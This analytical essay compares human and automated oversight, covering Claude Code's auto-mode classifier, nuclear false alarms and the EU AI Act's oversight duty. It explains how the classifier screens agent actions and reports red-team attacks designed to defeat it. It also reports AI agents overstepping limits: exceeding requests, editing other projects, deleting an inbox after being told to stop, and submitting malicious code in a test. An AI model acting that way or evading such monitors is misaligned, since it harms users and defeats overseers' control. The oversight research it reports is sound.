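Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before every file change and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as risky (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers still had to switch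 it on. Anthropic had planned to make it the default for them too within about a month, but on 22 October it promised only to email their administrators before doing so.

The classifier checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files without a check because reading can't damage anything, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions go through a fast first check that leans towards blocking, followed by a slower second check of whatever the first one blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the result.

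When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, are always blocked in auto mode, so a user who wants one of them has to leave that mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. It reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. This alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 99.9% were harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39%, which suggests that they read plans more critically. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the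 39% does not measure the share of harmful plans they catch.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic also tested its software on the same commands.

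| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. A person could catch some of the 11% that the software missed. If the testers' errors were independent of the software's, the testers would have caught only about one in seven of those commands. The two checks together would then have missed 9.5% of all the dangerous commands (the software's miss rate of 0.11 × the testers' miss rate of 0.864).

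The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, compared with about 16 expected if the two erred independently. Together they would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been unusually hard for people too. This pair therefore does not meet Campagner and colleagues' recommendation to combine a human and an AI that err on different cases.

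The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of that command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue from the session also can't explain the low early rate.

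There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to developers at work. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had little at stake, because the code wasn't theirs and a wrong click could harm nobody. A developer facing a command that would erase her own work would probably be more careful. But even if developers were three times as good as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half the software's rate. The finding that the software catches more than people do is therefore fairly safe, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

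The test also doesn't measure false overrides, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### Error rates on ordinary work

In figures Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an outside test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

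Anthropic's second check reduces false blocks but misses more dangerous actions. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the second check avoids about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is a good trade if a dangerous action does less than about 780 times the harm of a false block, which usually makes the agent try once more. The trade is clearly good for an experiment in a scratch folder but probably not for a company's live database, though developers who faced a block on every twelfth action might switch the protection off altogether.

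In a customer story about Gusto, a payroll company, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions included a blocked action and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the March false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could account for Gusto's figure.

Software has the advantage that its makers can improve it for everyone. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier with artificial cases designed to defeat it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. But software also risks a common-cause failure, because a command that gets past the classifier on one computer will probably get past it on others. People are less uniform. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the software missed.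 If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of stopping the same command, at least one would stop it about 40% of the time and could then warn the others. The chance of such a warning is a better reason to keep some human review than the protection it gives any one developer.

### Prompts that users had already switched off

Many users no longer answered the approval prompts, so for them the classifier replaced only a very partial check or none at all. Comparing it with a person who answers every prompt therefore overstates how much checking people did before. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without asking. Some 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began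 with prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users accepted that risk to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode may lead to less harm, but users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the figures don't cover sessions that were not flagged.

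In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, provided the reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

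### What approval costs

In an experiment by Yan, 34 people who approved or rejected each of an agent's 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 100 prompts a day would take a developer about 13 minutes. The interruptions are probably a bigger burden than the clicking, since she has to stay nearby and can't concentrate on anything else. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said this defeats the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The burden grows when a session lasts for hours or one person runs several agents at once. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* (2026), argues that human review then becomes the bottleneck.

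Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewing 1,000 prompts takes 2.2 hours, so a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands stops one for every 16 hours of review. If she reviews every command in addition to the software, she adds only the catches that the software misses, which are 6 of every 1,053 dangerous commands. Each additional catch therefore takes about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. That could still be worth it if the command would have destroyed a company's only copy of its customer records, but keeping a backup would cost less.

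Anthropic says that customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge. Teams that adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, and more pull requests mean more work for reviewers.

### Asking less often and more clearly

Asking for approval of only some actions can reduce reviewer fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first C prompts and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. A filter decides which of 125 actions, most of them difficult cases, to show the reviewer. Showing too few lets dangerous actions run without review, while showing too many tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. With C = 25, dangerous actions got through 57% of the time when the reviewer saw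 every action and 42% of the time when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions.

This follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is far too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If developers catch a similar share, showing them fewer prompts will not be enough, and the prompts will also have to become easier to judge.

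Most prompts display a command, and the user has to work out its effect. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision in 31 of the 290 accident reports. A short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Sometimes no description of a single action would be enough, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, an action may be harmful only in combination with earlier ones. The same paper cites older research in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app.

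Yan tested how people respond to clearer prompts. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money involved.

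| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Software asks about some actions | 10 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The 59.6% catch rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Plain language may be part of the reason, but these participants also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned something the assistant should not have been doing. Finding problems that often gives people good reason to keep reading the prompts.

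Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who reviewed every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Excluding that call, these people approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

The second row of the table shows the limits of combining software with a person who makes the final decision. The software caught all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another approach, and the user decides only in some cases. This avoids many bad approvals but causes more false blocks. Yan's software also stopped 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

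Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan can't say exactly why this group was more permissive than the others.

A sandbox, an isolated area in which the agent can do little damage, reduces approval prompts without anyone having to predict which commands are risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that running sandboxed actions automatically reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly, and the agent has to leave it to reach a real server.

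### Supervising the whole task

Instead of approving each step, developers can also review the agent's plan, interrupt it while it works, or check the finished product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes checking each action as "already showing strain". Its alternatives include reviewing plans before the agent starts and redirecting it mid-task.

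People seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

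This could be a sensible use of attention, but the numbers don't show that it is safer. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted, and nobody measured how many of the agent's mistakes they caught. They may have interrupted more because they gave it harder tasks. Claude Code also asked for approval of everything by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people who wanted the agent to have more independence from the start but took a while to change the settings. People were less involved in complex tasks, where there was more to check. They oversaw 67% of the agent's actions on those tasks and 87% on simple ones, according to The Decoder.

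Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Most combined several kinds of supervision.

| What they said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
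| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the first figure is probably too high and the second too low. One developer with three hours until a deadline described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

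An agent's plan is a good thing for people to review because it is shorter than a list of commands and comes before any damage. But they may then trust the plan to tell them what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews in which experienced developers trusted plans in this way. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, two developers had agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the developers had asked. One developer gave an agent access to a workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed others as well.

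*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the first error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which gives a rough idea of how many failures a plan review could prevent. In 37 of the runs (39%), the error arose in setting up the task or choosing a plan or action. In most of the others, it arose later, for example in carrying out an operation or reading its result. Perfect review of the initial plan would therefore have prevented at most about two fifths of these failures. The share for coding agents could be quite different, because the runs were mostly attempts to answer research questions, not to write software, and because an AI model traced the errors.

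The same data are a good reason to check on the agent while it works. The first error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. There would often have been an error for a person to find halfway through. In 56 runs, the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy if the person had only restored an earlier state, so the person would also have had to change the agent's instructions.

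Finding an agent's errors is still hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that looks things up on the web. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the people whose agent estimated the price noticed that it had.

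In the second study, participants judged finished answers with different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries and the numbers were small, but the participants' comments suggest a reason for the difference. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach was reasonable, and the flowchart mainly showed that approach. Participants spent an average of six to nine minutes on each answer, partly because they were thinking aloud.

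The team then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The time saved is useful, but a company that judged the display by its reviewers' confidence would overestimate its safety.

Interrupting an agent also works only if the agent stops. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop. An agent may not follow an instruction typed into the conversation, so a stop button has to cut off the agent's access by some means that doesn't depend on the agent.

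The last opportunity to reject code is the review before a change becomes part of the shared product. During a test in the United Kingdom in July 2026, a software project's human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted. This kind of review has advantages over an approval prompt because the reviewer sees the whole change, can take her time and didn't ask for the work herself. But it can also become less thorough. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which teams merged pull requests written with AI faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Developers who stop approving individual commands could spend some of the time they save on this review, but they should still approve the few irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

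## The human decision to launch nuclear weapons

A state cannot undo a mistaken nuclear launch the way a developer who approves a harmful command can often restore a backup. A company can also change its approval rules after an accident, but after a nuclear launch the people who would have changed the rules may be dead. The people who set launch rules also have no experience to draw on, because no nuclear-armed state has ever come under nuclear attack.

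Designers of nuclear command systems face what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because most safeguards that block an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. A coded lock that stops a crew from firing a warhead without orders, for example, also stops a crew with genuine orders if its headquarters was destroyed before it could send the code. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), each nuclear-armed state has struck a slightly different balance between the two requirements.

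The two-person rule, which requires at least two people to agree to a step involving nuclear weapons, makes a wrongful launch less likely but also makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly turning his key and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to turn it on a proper order. If they act independently, requiring both keys instead of one cuts the chance of a wrongful launch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but roughly doubles the chance that a proper order fails, to about 1 in 50.

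Designers use locks and second keys to restrict people because they don't trust any one person with nuclear weapons. But they have also kept people in the launch decision because warning systems give false alarms.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not on board.

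The 1979 false alarm at NORAD occurred when software that simulated an attack, used for testing NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The incident is usually blamed on someone loading a training tape by mistake, an explanation that *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion.

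The officers had information that the display did not use. Satellites and some radars reported directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, and these showed no attack, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described this in a memo to President Carter, reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), and wrote that officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time to that judgment as eight minutes. Low political tension also helped by making officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

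Brown concluded that the system rightly "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". That is true of the officers who could see the sensor data, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, could not see it. In Robert Gates's later account, quoted by the National Security Archive, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

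The second alarm, on 3 June 1980, came from a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:25 a.m. SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, and 18 seconds later, 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Its screen later showed 2,020 missiles, while another display showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

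*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, gives three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. A program could have made at least the first and third checks, but nobody had written one, presumably because nobody expected a line test to produce a false attack warning. NORAD also could not see what its computers were sending to the other posts.

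Engineers then changed the format of the test message, gave NORAD a display of its outgoing warnings and added software to check them. The fixes for both alarms, including a separate test facility, cost over $16 million. People had caught a failure that the designers had not foreseen, and the designers could then automate part of the check. However, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

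### How well people handled the alarms

In June 1980, people quickly recognised that the alarms were false but were slow to act on this. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from several official accounts that don't fully agree. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything by 2:28, yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference of more senior officials to assess the threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The alarm ended at about 2:58, more than half an hour after it began.

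Hart and Goldwater write that the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction finds this account far too generous and suggests that the procedures were by then determining what happened. Its main lesson is that a human in the loop guarantees little, since operators who could see that the sensors showed nothing still gave weight to random numbers on a screen.

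SAC's duty officer is the clearest example, because his instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack gave him no more discretion than a program would have had. On 6 June the same fault reappeared while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC again told its crews to start their engines. SAC later changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. The old rule's low threshold made sense because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, and crews can reverse the alert by switching their engines off.

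Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to launching a nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". No one convened the final conference, which would have brought in the president. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as close, but some facts are also in dispute. Brown's memo states that no nuclear forces went on higher alert in 1979, whereas PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings in both episodes. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

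Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Officers who have learned to distrust their screens are less likely to start a war by accident, but they may lose minutes they need to respond to a real attack.

### What Petrov knew and what he prevented

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the period as one of high tension, with the United States openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

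He knew three things that the satellite software did not take into account. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the software unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Finally, ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes, though it could only have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did.

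Petrov's reasoning was good, but it rested on probabilities and could have been wrong. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have begun with a few missiles, and a new system can still detect a real attack.

Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. In the popular account, the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if he had confirmed the alarm. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they believed an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. He argues that Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own territory, and that at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's post and a decision. The computer sent the alarm up the chain of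 command automatically, so Petrov could not have withheld it. Podvig thinks the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made later retaliation possible.

Podvig's account is more specific about Soviet procedures and seems more convincing, but it describes what leaders planned to do, and nobody knows what they would have done that night. He also thinks Petrov deserves the praise. Petrov couldn't know how his superiors would react, and it took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

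### The case for automatic retaliation

Keeping a person in the decision to retaliate can weaken deterrence, even if that person never misjudges a warning. Once an attack has begun, retaliating cannot save its victims and will kill millions more people. A leader might refuse for that reason, or hesitate out of fear. An enemy who expects this, or who expects to kill the leader first, may be tempted to attack. The argument for automation is that if a machine is certain to retaliate, the enemy cannot hope to escape retaliation, and this predictability deters the attack.

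The case for automation depends on how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody retaliated and lose R if somebody did, and that he expects retaliation with probability r. He expects to gain from attacking only if (1 − r)·G > r·R, or r < G/(G + R). If he would lose 99 times what he could gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter him. Even a leader whose nerve is in doubt is far more likely than that to retaliate. Automation therefore adds little deterrence against an attacker who makes this calculation, unless he believes that a surprise strike on the leadership could bring r close to zero.

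The Soviet Union feared such a strike, so it developed a command system called Perimeter during the 1980s. The National Security Archive, which relies partly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes it as semi-automatic. The system checked for certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If these were met, a few officers in a deep underground bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

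By this account, people remained part of Perimeter, but it is unclear how much they could decide. Officers cut off from their leaders would have had little to go on besides the system's own indications. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter let a few people order a launch with so much automation. Perimeter may have been operating as late as the early 1990s, and the National Security Archive says only Russian declassification can show how it developed.

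A better argument for Perimeter than certainty of revenge is that it gives leaders less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. They know that their forces will respond even if they themselves are killed, so they can wait to see whether anything explodes, and explosions are much harder to mistake than dots on a screen. However, Perimeter could deter only enemies who knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

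War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, describes "dead hand" systems as the extreme result of preferring "always" to "never". States can also make retaliation more certain by hiding missiles on submarines or by letting lower-ranking commanders decide whether to launch. Arceneaux argues that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability. Submarines seem the safest of these options because they give people time to find out whether an attack is real.

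### What a warning is worth

The strongest objection to automatic launch on warning is that attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the probability of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects every real attack but also produces a false warning on 1 day in 1,000. In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 false warnings, so about 1% of warnings would signal a real attack.

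A machine that launched on every warning would almost always be responding to a false one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false warning would be 97%, while the chance of an attack would be less than 4%. Even if the machine deterred every attack, it would replace a small risk of nuclear war with a near certainty of one. By the break-even rule, if a war started by a false warning did as much harm as one started by an attack, false warnings would have to become at least 100 times rarer before the machine could be worthwhile.

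The real figures were less favourable than 1 in 1,000. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held four conferences to assess possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, about one every 137 days. Two followed the alarms already described, one followed a radar's detection of an old rocket body, and one followed a Soviet training launch of four missiles. At that rate, about 0.14% of warnings serious enough for a conference would signal a real attack.

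More evidence changes the probability greatly. In the table, a second sensor detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also giving a false warning when the first warning is false.

| Situation | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One warning on an ordinary day | 1% |
| The second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |
| The second sensor also warns, independently | 91% |
| The second sensor also warns, but 10% of false warnings affect both | 9% |
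| One warning in a crisis, when attack has probability 1 in 100 that day | 91% |

The second row is roughly what officers worked out in 1979 and 1980. The fourth row shows why direct data from the sensors were so valuable. If every screen had depended on NORAD's computer, one fault could have caused the same error on all of them.

In a crisis, the same warning from the same equipment becomes very persuasive. The political scientist Scott Sagan raises a similar concern, according to the National Security Archive. He argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous during serious tension or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles. In a crisis, a person who reasons correctly from the evidence would be more likely to launch by mistake. Even if 91% of such warnings were real, about one in 11 would be false.

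A program could do this arithmetic with the same probabilities, and would probably do it more consistently than a tired officer. The argument for keeping people in the decision is that they can use evidence nobody thought to include in the program, such as the absence of any explosion after a report that 220 missiles have landed. People can also decide to wait, which is usually right when the warning is doubtful and some weapons will survive an attack.

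### Why famous saves do not give a catch rate

Chatham House (2022), a British research institute, cites its own earlier study of cases of near nuclear use, which found that human judgement had frequently averted disaster. It adds that experts disagree about what counts as a near miss. The famous cases provide only a few successes, which are not enough to calculate how often human judgement stops a false warning from leading to a launch. That calculation would require knowing how many false warnings there were, how many would have led to a launch without human judgement, and how many times people judged wrongly.

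The number of attempts is uncertain. NORAD kept no records of false messages from computer faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. The American record includes 147 lower-level conferences about possible threats in those 18 months, none of which led to a launch. If each were an equal test, the catch rate would very probably be above 98%. But most were probably easy to resolve, and four successes in the four more serious conferences would be compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%.

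The record would also be missing failures because, as with the aircraft Wald studied, only the survivors can be examined. If people had missed one false alarm and it had caused a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count it. Survivors would therefore find a record without failures whether people caught 60% of false alarms or 99.9%.

People would also have to catch almost every false warning. If one occurred every 1,000 days, there would be about 18 in 50 years, and people would need a catch rate of 99.4% to have a 90% chance of catching them all. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require about 520 consecutive false warnings without a mistake, which would take about 1,400 years. Exercises could provide more cases, but officers who suspect an exercise may behave differently.

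### Promises of human control and wrongful orders

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. As of 2026, both remain political declarations rather than treaties. They do not provide for inspections or legally bind later governments, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, is not a party to either.

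The pledge by the three Western states is broader because it covers the information behind the decision. The Biden–Xi statement would allow AI to assess whether an attack is under way, provided a person decided what to do about it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that people already make these decisions using information that computers have processed. If a sophisticated program had produced the false picture in 1980, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its conclusion. Perimeter could be said to keep a human in control even if its officers were to obey its indications without question. A more useful commitment would require that the person have separate access to the sensors, time to use it, and permission to disbelieve the warning.

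Human control also lets a person give a terrible order. Wellerstein (2020) observes that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single leader appears to have the authority to order nuclear use. In the United States that is the president, and Jackson, in *Policy Roundtable*, writes that concerns about Donald Trump's judgement accelerated a renewed interest in nuclear questions. The two-person rule does little to prevent a wrongful order from such a leader, because it governs the people who carry out the order, and the order would come with valid codes.

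Officers might refuse an order they considered illegal, but depending on that is risky. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on American launch authority, describes ambiguity about legality as dangerous and the relevant norms as fragile. Training officers to hesitate would also make deterrence less certain.

A state could instead require a second official to agree before it uses nuclear weapons first. A leader considering a first strike when no attack is under way generally has time to persuade one other person. The usual objection, that missiles may arrive within minutes, applies to retaliation.

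## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union has written human oversight of certain AI systems into law, whereas the pledges on nuclear weapons are only political promises. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices, and AI built into those products can also be high-risk.

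Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's official online edition of the text, *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch it for faults and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because a person can know about a bias and still have it.

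For remote biometric identification, such as finding someone's face in camera footage, the deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum. This exception is odd because a false match does the most harm when it leads to an arrest or a deportation.

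Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and specifies no way to measure one. It also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so its effect depends heavily on how regulators and courts interpret it.

### When the duty begins

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. Lawmakers delayed it mainly because technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Standards are especially important for Article 14 because they could define "effectively overseen" in terms a provider can test.

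If a company's recruitment software is on the market before December 2027, Article 14 will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff know enough about the AI they use. Employers must now only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

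The later date will generally apply to software that marks polyps, because it is a medical device. The earlier date would very probably apply to a bail algorithm built with machine learning. Aircraft and cars come under separate EU safety laws, military systems are exempt, and an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk.

### Reasons that do not depend on error rates

Under the break-even rule, the value of human control depends on the errors people correct and the errors they introduce. Some reasons for human control would remain even if the two cancelled out.

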